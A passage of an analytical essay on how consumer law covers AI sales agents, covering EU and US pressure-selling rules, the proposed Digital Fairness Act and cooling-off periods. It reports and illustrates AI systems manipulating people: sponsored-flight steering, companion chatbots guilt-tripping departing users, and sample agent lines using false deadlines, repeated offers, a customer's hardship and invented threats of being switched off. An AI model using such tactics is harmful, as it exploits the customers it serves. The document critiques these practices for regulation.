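A more serious objection is that the answers also help the seller. Someone who reveals a budget of $900, a broken refrigerator and a baby at home has told the agent how much it can charge and how urgently they need to buy. In flight-booking tests by Wu and colleagues, models recommended the overpriced sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well-off. A law that made every shop ask about money would give sellers this information about every customer, along with a legal excuse for collecting it. European data protection law limits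 firms to using personal data for the purposes they have stated, but a firm can state its purposes broadly.

Applying this duty to ordinary goods could also be disrespectful to customers. People buy impractical shoes and cameras they'll hardly use, and most of them know what they are doing. A shop that refused to recommend a good camera to someone on a modest income would insult them. The duty exists in finance because customers can't easily judge the product and a mistake can ruin them, but neither is usually true of a camera.

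Applying a full suitability duty to all goods would be a mistake, but it makes sense to extend the duty to purchases that resemble financial products, such as long contracts, expensive training courses and goods sold on credit. Lenders in many countries must already check whether a borrower can repay, while a sales agent that persuades a customer to buy a more expensive product usually has no such duty.

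For everything else, a lighter rule modelled on the insurance test would be enough. The agent wouldn't have to ask anything, but its recommendation would have to fit what the customer had told it. If a customer said the gap was 60 centimetres wide, the agent couldn't recommend a refrigerator that needs 70. If they said they wanted to spend as little as possible, it couldn't recommend the most expensive model first.

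The budget is harder to regulate, because a seller can use it to help a customer or to exploit them. A good rule would let the agent use the budget, since the customer mentioned it for that purpose, but would require the agent to show the cheapest product that meets the customer's stated needs next to the one it recommends. If a $500 refrigerator fits the gap and holds enough food for the family, the customer with $900 should see it, and the agent may then explain why the $850 one is worth the extra money.

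An agent could get around this by first persuading the customer that they need an ice maker. The comparison should therefore use the needs the customer described before the agent recommended anything, which the transcript will show.

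## Rules against high-pressure selling

Rules against high-pressure selling cover how a sale came about, even if the product suits the customer. For example, a refrigerator can fit the customer's kitchen and budget, but the customer may have bought it only because the agent kept pressing after they said no.

### How European law defines pressure

The main European law on high-pressure selling is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It applies before, during and after a sale to all traders that target consumers in the EU. It generally doesn't protect business buyers, so the restaurant owner in AI-Salesman's sample instructions would have to rely on other laws.

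Under the directive, a practice is aggressive if it meets three conditions:

- The seller uses harassment, coercion or undue influence.
- This significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, or is likely to.
- As a result, the consumer makes a decision they would not have made otherwise, or is likely to.

Undue influence is the most relevant of the three methods for an AI sales agent because it requires no threat. It means exploiting a position of power over consumers to pressure them in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision.

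The directive also lists what a court or regulator should consider:

- the timing, place, nature and persistence of the practice
- threatening or abusive language or behaviour
- the use of a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement, if the seller knows about it
- unreasonable obstacles to cancelling or switching
- threats of action that the seller can't legally take.

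In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice applied the test to Orange Polska, a Polish telecoms company whose couriers brought contracts to customers and waited for them to sign. The court held that asking customers to decide in front of a courier was not aggressive in itself. But it could become aggressive if the courier warned that signing later would mean worse terms, or that the courier's employer might give them a bad report if the customer didn't sign. By the same reasoning, a chat agent does nothing wrong by waiting for an answer, but the messages it sends while waiting may be illegal.

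In a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the court accepted that cognitive biases can affect the decisions of the average consumer in this test. It also held that offering a loan and an insurance policy together was not automatically aggressive, so a regulator still has to show what effect the pressure had.

For some practices, the regulator can skip that step because the directive blacklists them as unfair in all circumstances. One is falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time in order to get an immediate decision. Others are persistent and unwanted solicitation by telephone, email or other remote media, and telling consumers outright that the seller's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy.

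The UK replaced its version of these rules with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which has covered unfair selling since April 2025. The act still bans harassment, coercion and undue influence, and it blacklists 32 practices. Under the act, people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, as well as their age, health or credulity.

Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* reports that the CMA has warned about AI agents that raise conversion rates through manipulative design and leave consumers worse off. Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers CMA guidance* concludes that the CMA will not treat an agent's autonomy or technical complexity as a mitigating factor.

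### Telephone selling in the United States

American law has more detailed rules for telephone sales. Under the FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule, sales callers must promptly say who is selling, that the call is a sales call, and what is for sale. They may not call before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m., use threats or intimidation, call again after a person has asked the seller to stop, or call someone repeatedly "with intent to annoy, abuse, or harass".

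To enforce that last rule, a regulator would have to prove that somebody at the firm intended to annoy people, a weakness Paul Ohm also found in hacking laws. The limits on calling hours and the duty to stop on request are easier to enforce because a regulator can check call records for violations.

The rule also covers only telephone calls. An agent in a website's chat window falls under the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which doesn't list forbidden hours or methods.

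The more important law for AI voices is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which requires a person's consent before most calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, ruled that AI-generated voices are artificial voices under the act. The FCC's rules therefore require a firm to get a customer's written consent before its agent makes a sales call. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful.

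The ruling took effect immediately, but it now carries less weight in court. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal district courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the act. A firm facing a lawsuit can therefore argue that a voice able to hold a conversation isn't what Congress meant by an artificial voice in 1991. That argument looks difficult, since a synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. The written-consent requirement is easier to attack, because the act requires only "prior express consent".

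Consent determines whether the agent may call. It does little to protect a customer who ticked a box on a form last year from an agent that patiently keeps trying to persuade them during the call.

### Four tactics in a conversation

An AI sales agent could use all four of these tactics in one chat with the customer from the previous section, whose refrigerator has broken and who has a baby at home.

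| Tactic | What the agent might write | Closest EU rule | Closest US telephone rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| False urgency | "This price ends in ten minutes," when it doesn't | Blacklisted: false time limits | Ban on misrepresenting an offer |
| Persistence after a refusal | "What if I took off another 5%?" after three refusals | Persistence as a factor; blacklisted if it amounts to persistent, unwanted solicitation | Duty to stop calling on request |
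| Emotional appeal | "I've loved helping you. Are you really going to leave now?" | Undue influence, if it significantly impairs choice | Ban on threats and intimidation |
| Use of a known hardship | "Can you risk the baby's milk going off?" | Exploiting a grave misfortune that the seller knows about | None specific to hardship |

False urgency is the easiest high-pressure tactic to regulate by law. The regulator needs the transcript and the firm's price records. If the agent said a price would expire within the hour and the records show the same price an hour later, the statement was false.

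A firm can get around the ban on false time limits by using software to give each customer a personal discount that really does expire after ten minutes. The agent's statement is then true, but the customer is under the same pressure. A regulator would have to use the general test and show that the timing significantly impaired the customer's choice. Few shops could have set a separate deadline for every visitor when staff had to keep track of them, but a program can do so at practically no cost.

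Persistence is harder to judge because the law sets no limit on the number of offers. One more offer after a refusal can be useful, for example if the customer said no because of the price and a cheaper model is in stock, but a fifth is probably just pressure. The European blacklist seems to be aimed at repeated calls and emails, and it isn't clear that several offers in a chat the customer started count as unwanted solicitation.

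In the United States, whether a seller must stop calling depends on what the customer says. Many polite people say only "No, thank you", which refuses the offer but not further calls, as "Don't call me again" would. An AI agent could easily learn to recognise the difference, and a firm that wants more sales has a reason to let it keep calling customers who haven't explicitly asked it to stop. Results for offers made after a refusal would therefore be useful, but the Javo trial reported none.

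The European rule against exploiting a customer's misfortune applies only if the trader was aware of it, but perhaps no employee read the customer's message about the baby. If a firm answers for its agent as it does for an employee, as the CMA holds, then it should also count as knowing what the customer told the agent. Otherwise it could avoid the rule by making sure that no human ever looked at the chats.

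The hardship must also be grave enough to impair the customer's judgement. A bereavement like Jake Moffatt's probably would be, but a broken refrigerator might not. Mentioning a hardship doesn't necessarily exploit it. An agent that writes, "With a baby at home you'll want next-day delivery, and these two models can arrive tomorrow," uses the same fact to narrow the choice to what the customer needs. It would exploit the hardship if it used it to discourage the customer from thinking the purchase over.

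### What happens when users say goodbye

Emotional appeals are the least regulated of the four tactics, and the best evidence about them comes from companion apps. The chatbots in these apps act as friends or partners, and the apps' makers earn more when users stay longer.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp examined how six companion apps replied when users said goodbye, using 200 farewells per app. Five of the apps used emotional manipulation, on average in about 37% of their replies. Their chatbots suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, acted hurt, pressed for an answer, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, designed for wellbeing, did none of this, so a companion chatbot doesn't have to behave this way.

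In later experiments with about 3,300 American adults, manipulative farewells increased activity in the chat after a user's goodbye by up to 14 times. The increase is so large partly because people who get an ordinary goodbye have little reason to keep writing. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, and some were replying to object.

People who recognised these tactics as manipulative were also more inclined to stop using the app and speak badly of it, especially when the chatbot had sounded needy or coercive. A company that depends on monthly subscriptions to its companion app has some reason to care about this, but a shop that sells a customer one refrigerator every twelve years has much less.

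None of these people was buying anything, so the study doesn't show that pressuring customers to stay when they say goodbye increases sales. The experiments with Gemini 3 Pro also suggested that emotional tricks may add little to an agent's persuasiveness. But a seller can still gain from keeping customers in the conversation, because the agent has more time to make offers. A hint such as "Before you go, there's one thing I haven't told you about this model" would probably keep some customers there, and it contains no threat or provably false statement.

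Under the blacklist's one rule about pity, a human seller may not say, "I'll lose my job if you don't buy." The ban may not apply as written to an AI agent that writes, "They'll switch me off if I don't make a sale," because the agent has no job or livelihood to lose. The statement would still be misleading if it was untrue. A rule against agents inventing feelings or personal consequences to win a sale would address this more directly.

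### The AI Act and significant harm

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans two kinds of manipulative AI system. The first uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The second exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

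Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025) explains that both bans have a threshold of significant harm, which the bank's chatbot might not have reached. The consumer directive has no such threshold, so it makes a false deadline illegal even if the customer gets an excellent refrigerator at a fair price.

This threshold excludes most ordinary selling. Suppose an agent uses invented deadlines to sell a €40 warranty to 3,000 people:

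total loss = 3,000 × €40 = €120,000

No single customer has suffered much. The act refers to harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator could argue for adding the losses together, and under its recitals harm can build up over time. But it is unclear whether a court would treat 3,000 small losses as one significant harm. An agent that pushes payday loans on people in serious debt is a much clearer case, because a single loan can do lasting damage and the agent would be exploiting the borrower's economic situation.

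The threshold is justified because Article 5 bans systems outright and carries the act's heaviest fines, so applying it to every pushy chatbot would be excessive. Under the recitals, common, lawful commercial practices such as advertising should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. Lack of intent to harm is no defence if the manipulation caused harm. The ban is therefore more useful against habits that a model picked up in training than the American rule on repeated calls, which depends on intent.

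According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the EU's AI Act places minimal obligations on most sales chatbots unless they are explicitly manipulative. Customers therefore have to rely on consumer law for protection against everyday sales pressure, and the European Commission now wants to rewrite that law.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* to replace the 2005 directive. The Act would keep the directive's rules on misleading and aggressive practices, along with its blacklist. As a regulation, it would apply directly in all 27 member states, which now each have their own version of the rules.

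Article 10, in the proposal's new chapter on digital fairness, would forbid traders to design, organise or operate online interfaces in a way that is likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the Digital Services Act already has similar wording, but only for online platforms. Article 10 would cover every trader with an online interface, including a shop that sells only its own refrigerators.

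A new part of the blacklist would ban ten manipulative designs, often called dark patterns. They include repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways of refusing (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). The first is close to what an agent does when it makes a fourth offer after three refusals. If it were banned, the regulator would not have to prove that persistence had impaired the customer's choice.

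How the ban would treat urgency is less clear. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) describes a ban on false claims that products are almost sold out. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* describes a broader ban on creating an impression of scarcity, and also lists presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. If the ban covers only false claims, the personal discount with a real ten-minute deadline would remain outside the blacklist. Parliament and the EU's Council of national governments could settle this by extending the ban to deadlines that exist only to hurry the customer.

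The proposal would also change the directive's test for vulnerable consumers, which now refers to "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". It would replace infirmity with disability and add "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A regulator could then judge a sales conversation from the position of someone who has just been bereaved, rather than an average shopper.

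Experts disagree about how much this would achieve. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that exhaustion, loneliness and money worries can change how people respond to commercial pressure. The gravity requirement could exclude many of these situations. A tired parent shopping at midnight is easier to pressure than the same person at noon, but few courts would call tiredness a grave misfortune. An AI agent can detect and exploit both the late hour and the parent's short, distracted replies.

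### Limits on personalised offers

Article 12 of the proposal would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the profile uses specially protected data, such as data about health or religion. Profiling is the automated analysis of personal data to assess a person.

Grief and debt aren't specially protected categories of data. A firm could therefore still use a customer's bereavement or overdraft to choose an advertisement, unless doing so broke the general rules on aggressive selling. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 does not include this ban.

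Article 13 would forbid prices based on profiling that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Other customers would have only the existing right to be told that an automated system has personalised the price. An agent could therefore charge a well-off customer more for the same refrigerator, as long as the firm disclosed that the price was personalised.

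Neither article would require traders to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. This protects privacy, but it also lets a web shop that knows little about its visitors avoid the ban. Customers do tell a sales agent about themselves, however. If someone types "My husband died last week and I need to sort out the house", the firm has all the certainty it needs that the customer is vulnerable, and the transcript proves that the firm was told.

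### Rules for agents that make contracts

Articles 26 and 27 deal directly with AI agents, though mainly those that buy. They cover software that can make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as entering into a contract, without human intervention. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, concludes that the articles cover a retailer's own shopping assistant as well as an independent one.

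On first use, consumers would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none. But if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer chose. The rule would suit a general assistant that carries sponsored products. A compulsory pause may work better than the disclosures in the bookshop and fund experiments, though the customer would still be confirming a choice the agent had already talked them into.

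Article 26 doesn't apply to financial services, so it would not help the customers whose bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund. It also seems to exclude agents that persuade customers and then send them to an ordinary checkout, because the customer concludes the contract there. Most of the sales agents in the experiments worked roughly this way.

Article 17 addresses emotional pressure as part of its rules on features that encourage compulsive use. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it lists certain AI interactions alongside autoplay and endless scrolling, and that it mostly requires firms to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered requiring them to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Users who don't want a companion app to act hurt would therefore have to find the setting and turn that behavior off themselves.

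Another clause may help that user more. Sibony and colleagues note that under it, continuing to use a service would expressly count as a transactional decision, which the rules on unfair practices protect. A chatbot that pressured someone into staying could then break the law even if it sold them nothing.

### Is a sales line an interface?

Article 10 is about interfaces. It may also cover the pressure an AI sales agent puts on customers through what it says, depending partly on how broadly a court interprets "interface".

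Article 10 follows the wording of the Digital Services Act, which defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps. If the same meaning applies here, a chat agent is an interface, and a firm that writes its instructions is designing and operating one. A sales line the agent types would be part of how the interface works. A firm could argue that dark patterns involve buttons, menus and pop-ups, and that a sentence composed once for a single customer is more like a salesperson's remark.

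The broader reading seems better, at least for recurring pressure. A single strange reply is harder to call a design choice, but if an agent makes a fourth offer in thousands of chats, the cause lies in its instructions or training, which are design choices as much as the colour of a button is.

Article 10 should apply to what a sales agent says aloud in an app or on a website just as it applies to what the agent types. It is less clear whether it covers ordinary telephone calls, because software produces the voice but the customer may not be online. If Article 10 left out such calls, a firm could avoid high-pressure selling in its chat window and still use it by phone.

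Despite the gap, the rules carried over from the old directive would still protect callers from harassment, undue influence and false deadlines, because they apply to anything a trader says or does to sell a product, online or offline. But the ten new bans might not cover telephone calls, and a regulator would more often have to prove that the pressure had affected the average consumer.

The Commission could have avoided the problem with a broader definition of commercial practices. Before the proposal, DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) had called for one that would capture "all influences, designs, and interactions consumers encounter online". Lawmakers could still add a sentence to Article 10 stating that an interface includes what an automated system writes or says to a consumer.

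The proposal contains one broader rule, Article 29, which would ban any conduct that undermines compliance with the new chapter, including interface design. Suppose an agent has to let the customer choose whether to confirm each purchase, and it writes, "Most people just let me handle everything." That sentence could break Article 29 if it undermines a free choice, whether or not it counts as part of an interface.

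### Fines and the argument over the proposal

The European Commission can currently coordinate national authorities in consumer cases but can't fine companies itself. Under a related proposal, it could investigate large cross-border cases and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Foo and Biesemans (2026) report in *EU threatens significant fines for unfair online trade practices* that these powers would cover practices that push people to buy more. In coordinated cases, national authorities would keep their own power to fine, with a maximum fine of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

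The difference can be large. For a firm with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion, of which €100 million comes from the affected countries:

Commission fine: up to 6% × €1 billion = €60 million

national fine: up to 4% × €100 million = €4 million, or more where national law allows it

According to European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Apple, Google, TikTok and others opposed the act before seeing its text, telling the Commission that existing law already deals with these harms. They are largely right about pressure in sales conversations, since lying about a deadline has been illegal since the 2005 directive took effect. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often covers manipulative design too, but says such design has still spread because regulators must prove unfairness through complicated assessments. That is a good reason for a longer blacklist,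 especially for agents that can change their wording in every chat.

BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from the European consumer organisation, puts the financial harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion a year or more. The Commission expects its measures to prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of lost time. Neither estimate separates out the harm caused by AI sales agents.

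Christoph Busch, whose work on buying agents came up earlier, defends the proposal. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), he calls it the largest reform of consumer law in 20 years and says it closes gaps left by the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. His main criticism is that the new protection for trial subscriptions would cover free trials but not those that cost a token euro. Busch is well placed to judge the rules on AI agents, but he isn't a detached observer, because the Commission's impact assessment draws on his research.

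Sibony and colleagues are more cautious, leaving open whether the proposal would protect consumers well enough from AI agents. They also criticise the Commission's power to update the blacklist, which would cover only the digital part. This limit could matter for AI sellers on the telephone. The Commission could ban a new high-pressure tactic in chat windows fairly quickly, but banning the same tactic on ordinary calls might require a new law.

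The proposed rules won't help customers soon, because Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. Busch and colleagues cite a timetable under which the whole act would be binding by 2030 at the latest. Until then, European regulators will have to rely on the 2005 rules, which already let them act against an AI seller that gives a false deadline or exploits a customer's bereavement, if they can obtain the transcript.

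## Cooling-off periods

Customers who gave in to pressure often can't prove it. A cooling-off period lets them cancel without proof, whether the seller deceived them, wore them down or did nothing wrong. The right to cancel could therefore help against AI persuasion that breaks no rule. But lawmakers designed it for sales made in person at the customer's home, and in the United States it is still largely limited to those sales.

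### From the doorstep to the checkout

The FTC adopted its Cooling-Off Rule in 1972 after identifying five abuses in doorstep selling. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (2015) lists them: salesmen tricked their way inside, used high-pressure tactics, misrepresented the goods, charged high prices for poor quality, and were a nuisance by turning up uninvited. Some commenters told the agency that people signed contracts just to get the salesman to leave.

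Mail order and web shops added a second reason for cooling-off periods, because their customers can't see the goods before buying. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 gives this reason for distance sales in its recitals. For doorstep sales, it gives the reason that customers may have been surprised or put under psychological pressure.

The second reason applies to AI sales chats as it does to any web shop, since someone who buys a refrigerator by chat can't inspect it first either. The first applies less clearly, because closing a chat window is easier than getting a salesman to leave your home, and many customers open the chat themselves. But only one of the five abuses the FTC listed requires a home visit, and a voice agent that cold-calls customers is as uninvited as a doorstep salesman.

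### Three days, 14 days or none

The FTC's cooling-off rule gives the buyer three business days to cancel. It covers sales of $25 or more at the buyer's home and $130 or more at other temporary places of sale, such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds. The seller must explain the right to cancel aloud and in writing, and provide two copies of a cancellation form. The eCFR's *§ 429.1 The Rule* requires the receipt or contract to be in the same language as the sales talk. The rule excludes insurance and land, as well as securities sold by registered brokers.

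The rule also excludes sales made entirely by mail or telephone, and the FTC reads it as excluding sales made entirely over the internet, provided buyer and seller don't meet before delivery. A customer who buys from an AI sales agent entirely by chat or phone therefore gets no cooling-off period under this rule. The exclusion made sense for customers who filled in a catalogue form alone, but it makes less sense when an AI agent can answer their every objection.

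The EU gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most distance contracts, with no minimum price. If the trader fails to tell them about this right, they get up to 12 months more. The trader must refund the price and standard delivery, but the customer usually pays to send the goods back, which can be a serious deterrent for bulky items such as refrigerators. The UK kept nearly the same rules in its Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013.

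| Rule | Time to cancel | Covers a sale made wholly by chat or phone? | When the period starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Cooling-Off Rule | 3 business days | No | The sale |
| EU Consumer Rights Directive | 14 days | Yes | Delivery for goods, the contract for services |
| UK regulations of 2013 | 14 days | Yes | Delivery for goods, the contract for services |
| EU rules on distance financial services | 14 days, or 30 for personal pensions | Yes | The contract, or receipt of its terms if later |

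Life insurance often has a longer cooling-off period, such as 30 days in the UK and a "free look" of ten days or more in most American states.

The European rules make many exceptions to the right to withdraw, including air tickets, hotel rooms for fixed dates, perishable food, goods made to the customer's specifications, and financial products whose price moves with the market. Fund units belong to that last group, so a customer whose bank's chatbot sold them the worse of two index funds would have no right to withdraw.

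An AI agent can also talk a customer into giving up the right to cancel. Buyers of digital content lose this right if they agree to immediate access and acknowledge that they are giving it up, which Inside Privacy describes as common in streaming and gaming. An agent can prompt that agreement with a question that sounds like good service, such as "Shall I switch it on now, so you can start tonight?" A customer who accepts an offer to engrave their initials on a watch also loses the right, because the watch becomes a made-to-order item. A sensible rule would keep the waiver out of the conversation and put it on a separate screen with fixed wording.

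### The withdrawal button

Since 19 June 2026, traders in the EU have had to provide an online withdrawal function for contracts that consumers conclude through a website or app. Before that, News.at's *Online-Verträge können künftig einfacher widerrufen werden* (2026) reports, firms frequently hid the option to withdraw in the small print or made customers contact them.

The withdrawal function works in two steps. The customer first clicks a button labelled "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear, and gives a name, the contract details and an address for the confirmation. The customer then confirms the withdrawal with a second button, after which the trader must send a receipt with the date and time. The function must remain available throughout the withdrawal period. ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function* explains that customers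 must be able to withdraw where they concluded the contract, and that older ways of withdrawing, such as email, remain valid.

The natural place for the withdrawal button is therefore in or beside the chat window when the sale is made in a chat. A customer can also withdraw by any clear statement, so typing "I want to cancel my order" to the agent should be enough. But a contract made on an ordinary phone call involves no online interface, so a customer who buys from a voice agent may have the 14-day withdrawal period but no button.

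Halm (2026), in *Widerrufsbutton?*, reports that almost one in three German shops in a recent check had no withdrawal button on the pages examined, more than four months after the deadline. The Commission has until 31 July 2030 to report on how the withdrawal function is working, according to the procedure file on Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation.

The law may change before then. Along with the Digital Fairness Act, the Commission proposed a simplification directive, COM(2026) 1110, which would amend the Consumer Rights Directive. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission describes the changes as targeted amendments that reduce traders' paperwork while maintaining consumer protection. Osborne Clarke noted that the Commission had earlier considered "rebalancing" the right of withdrawal for streaming subscriptions.

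The 14-day withdrawal period seems safe for now. Retail-News' *Händlerbund fordert 7-Tage-Widerrufsfrist im Onlinehandel* (2026) reports that a German traders' association was still asking for seven days on 1 December, which suggests that the Commission hadn't offered them. The association also wants flat-rate compensation for goods that lose value and new rules on delivery costs and damage in transit. Returns cost shops money, and other customers end up paying for some of it. But halving the period would take time away from people who were talked into a purchase as well as from those who buy goods planning to use and return them.

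### A subscription sold at 11:40 p.m.

Suppose a fitness company's AI agent sells a tired customer a year of online coaching in a chat at 11:40 p.m. on Tuesday 1 December 2026. The customer pays the full price of 240 dollars or euros at once, and the coaching starts immediately at their request.

In the United States, the FTC's rule gives this customer no time to cancel. If a salesperson had sold the same subscription in the customer's living room that evening, the customer would have had until midnight on Friday 4 December. Some states let customers cancel particular contracts, such as gym memberships, but these rights may not cover an app. Federal law on online subscriptions requires a simple way to stop recurring charges, which would let the customer avoid paying for a second year but would not refund the first. Otherwise, the customer has to rely on the company's refund policy or show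 that the agent misled them.

In the EU, the customer has until the end of Tuesday 15 December. If they withdraw after ten days, they owe only for the coaching they had:

charge = price × days used ÷ days in the contract = €240 × 10 ÷ 365 = €6.58

The company must refund the other €233.42, and it can charge the €6.58 only if the customer expressly asked for an early start and had been told about the charge. This calculation follows a 2020 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice about a German dating site. A customer had bought a year's membership for €523.95 and withdrawn after four days, and the company had demanded €392.96. Four days of a year's membership, calculated by time alone, come to €5.74. A customer in the UK would also have 14 days to withdraw, though the EU's button requirement doesn't apply there.

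The outcome changes if the agent sells a library of downloadable workout videos and gets the customer to waive the right to withdraw, or if it starts with a 30-day free trial. Inside Privacy notes that the directive gives only one opportunity to withdraw, at the start of the contract, so the 14 days would normally run out before the first payment. In the EU's review of its consumer law, as summarised by the law firm Freshfields, 29% of consumers said that free trials often turned into paid subscriptions without their knowledge. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 provides a second cooling-off period when a trial becomes a paid contract or a subscription renews for a year or more, but the government scheduled that part to start later than the rest.

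### Why so few people cancel

Nobody seems to have counted how many people cancel because an AI agent talked them into buying. The return rate gives a rough upper limit, which was 4.0% of orders in the Javo trial. Those returns include broken goods and wrong sizes, so the share of orders returned because customers regretted being persuaded must have been smaller.

A low cancellation rate could mean that customers were happy or that they didn't know they could cancel. According to Freshfields, the EU's review found that only 54% of traders gave the required information about the 14-day right to cancel, and that some withdrawal procedures were complicated. Even customers who know about the right may put off returning a product until the 14 days have passed. People also tend to value things more once they own them.

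The bookshop experiment removed most of these obstacles, yet only about one in seven of the readers who had kept their book gave it up after the researchers explained the promotion. A real cooling-off period doesn't include that explanation, so it should have less effect on purchases of inexpensive items like these.

### Does persuasion wear off in time?

A cooling-off period works best against pressure that passes quickly. The customer with the coaching subscription may see the charge on Wednesday and regret signing up. Even three days might be enough for the effects of tiredness, flattery or a false deadline to wear off.

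Conviction fades more slowly. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, roughly 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect faded at a steady rate, the share left after a given number of days would be:

share left = 0.4^(days ÷ 30)

That leaves 91% of the effect after three days, 65% after 14 and 40% after 30. The calculation is crude, because it is based on opinions rather than purchases and the effect may well fade fastest in the first few days. Still, it suggests that most of an agent's persuasive effect could remain when the customer's time to cancel runs out.

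New information can change a customer's mind when time alone doesn't. A refrigerator that rattles or a coaching app that keeps crashing will do so however good the sales talk was. Fourteen days of use are a fair test of these purchases, but not of a pension, which looks the same after 14 days as it did at the start. A longer period wouldn't change that.

The right to cancel can even help the seller. When a customer wants to sleep on it, an agent can truthfully and effectively reply, "You can cancel any time in the next two weeks, so there's no risk." If most customers who hear this never get round to cancelling, the protection serves as a sales argument.

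### Changing when the customer decides

A delay before payment avoids much of this problem because the sale lapses unless a customer who still wants the product comes back to confirm, whereas a cooling-off period lets the sale stand unless an unhappy customer cancels. British car dealers must already delay sales of GAP insurance, which covers the gap between a written-off car's insurance payout and what the owner paid or still owes. Since 2015 they have had to wait two clear days after giving the customer the required information before concluding the sale, although the customer may choose to go ahead after one. The Financial Conduct Authority later found that dealers sold less of this insurance as a result.

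A delay can hurt customers too. A family whose refrigerator has broken needs a new one today, and a traveller may lose a cheap fare by waiting. The agent could also use the delay to send more messages. A delay seems worth requiring for long or expensive contracts that the customer didn't seek out, as long as the agent must not contact the customer until they return.

A longer cancellation period only for sales closed by an AI is less attractive. By the rough calculation above, less of the agent's influence would remain after 30 days than after 14, but a firm could avoid the rule by having an employee type the last message or by sending the customer to an ordinary checkout. The EU's doorstep-selling rules are a better model, since they let member states extend the period to 30 days for unsolicited home visits. A similar extension for unsolicited sales calls would depend on who started the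 conversation, which call records show, and would apply equally to people and machines.

The most useful change may be to bar the agent from selling to customers who are trying to withdraw from a purchase. A withdrawal button achieves little if it opens a chat with the agent that made the sale, which already has a record of what persuaded the customer. The companion apps' replies to users who said goodbye show how such a conversation might go. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) recommends interfaces that make consumer rights easy to use, including an easy way to cancel. A ban on persuasion during withdrawal would follow the same approach.

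In 2023 the FTC proposed a similar requirement for subscriptions. Sellers would have had to ask customers who were cancelling whether they wanted to hear any offers before making one. The FTC dropped that requirement from the final rule in 2024, and a federal court struck down the whole rule on procedural grounds in 2025. Sellers object that many cancellations come from problems they could fix, such as a forgotten password. The agent can still help customers who want it to fix these problems, but it should record and confirm the cancellation before offering.

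A reminder would cost even less. EU law already requires one for some financial services. If a customer signs less than a day after getting the required information, the trader must send a reminder, one to seven days after the signing, that the customer has a right to withdraw. Anyone who buys a year's subscription from an AI agent at 11:40 p.m. could get a similar message the next morning. The agent that made the sale shouldn't write this message, which would include the price, the last day to cancel and a link to the cancellation button.

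## How compliance could be tested

A ban on selling to customers who are trying to cancel achieves little unless someone can find out whether an agent obeys it. Regulators already check human sellers through mystery shopping, in which testers pose as ordinary customers. They also listen to recorded calls, read firms' customer files, and look for products or branches that attract unusually many complaints.

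Between March and September 2012 the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, sent mystery shoppers to six large banks and building societies to ask for advice on investing a lump sum. In 11% of the 231 visits, the adviser recommended something unsuitable. In another 15%, the adviser didn't learn enough about the customer to know what would suit them. In 2014 the regulator's successor fined one of the banks, Santander UK, £12.4 million over its investment advice.

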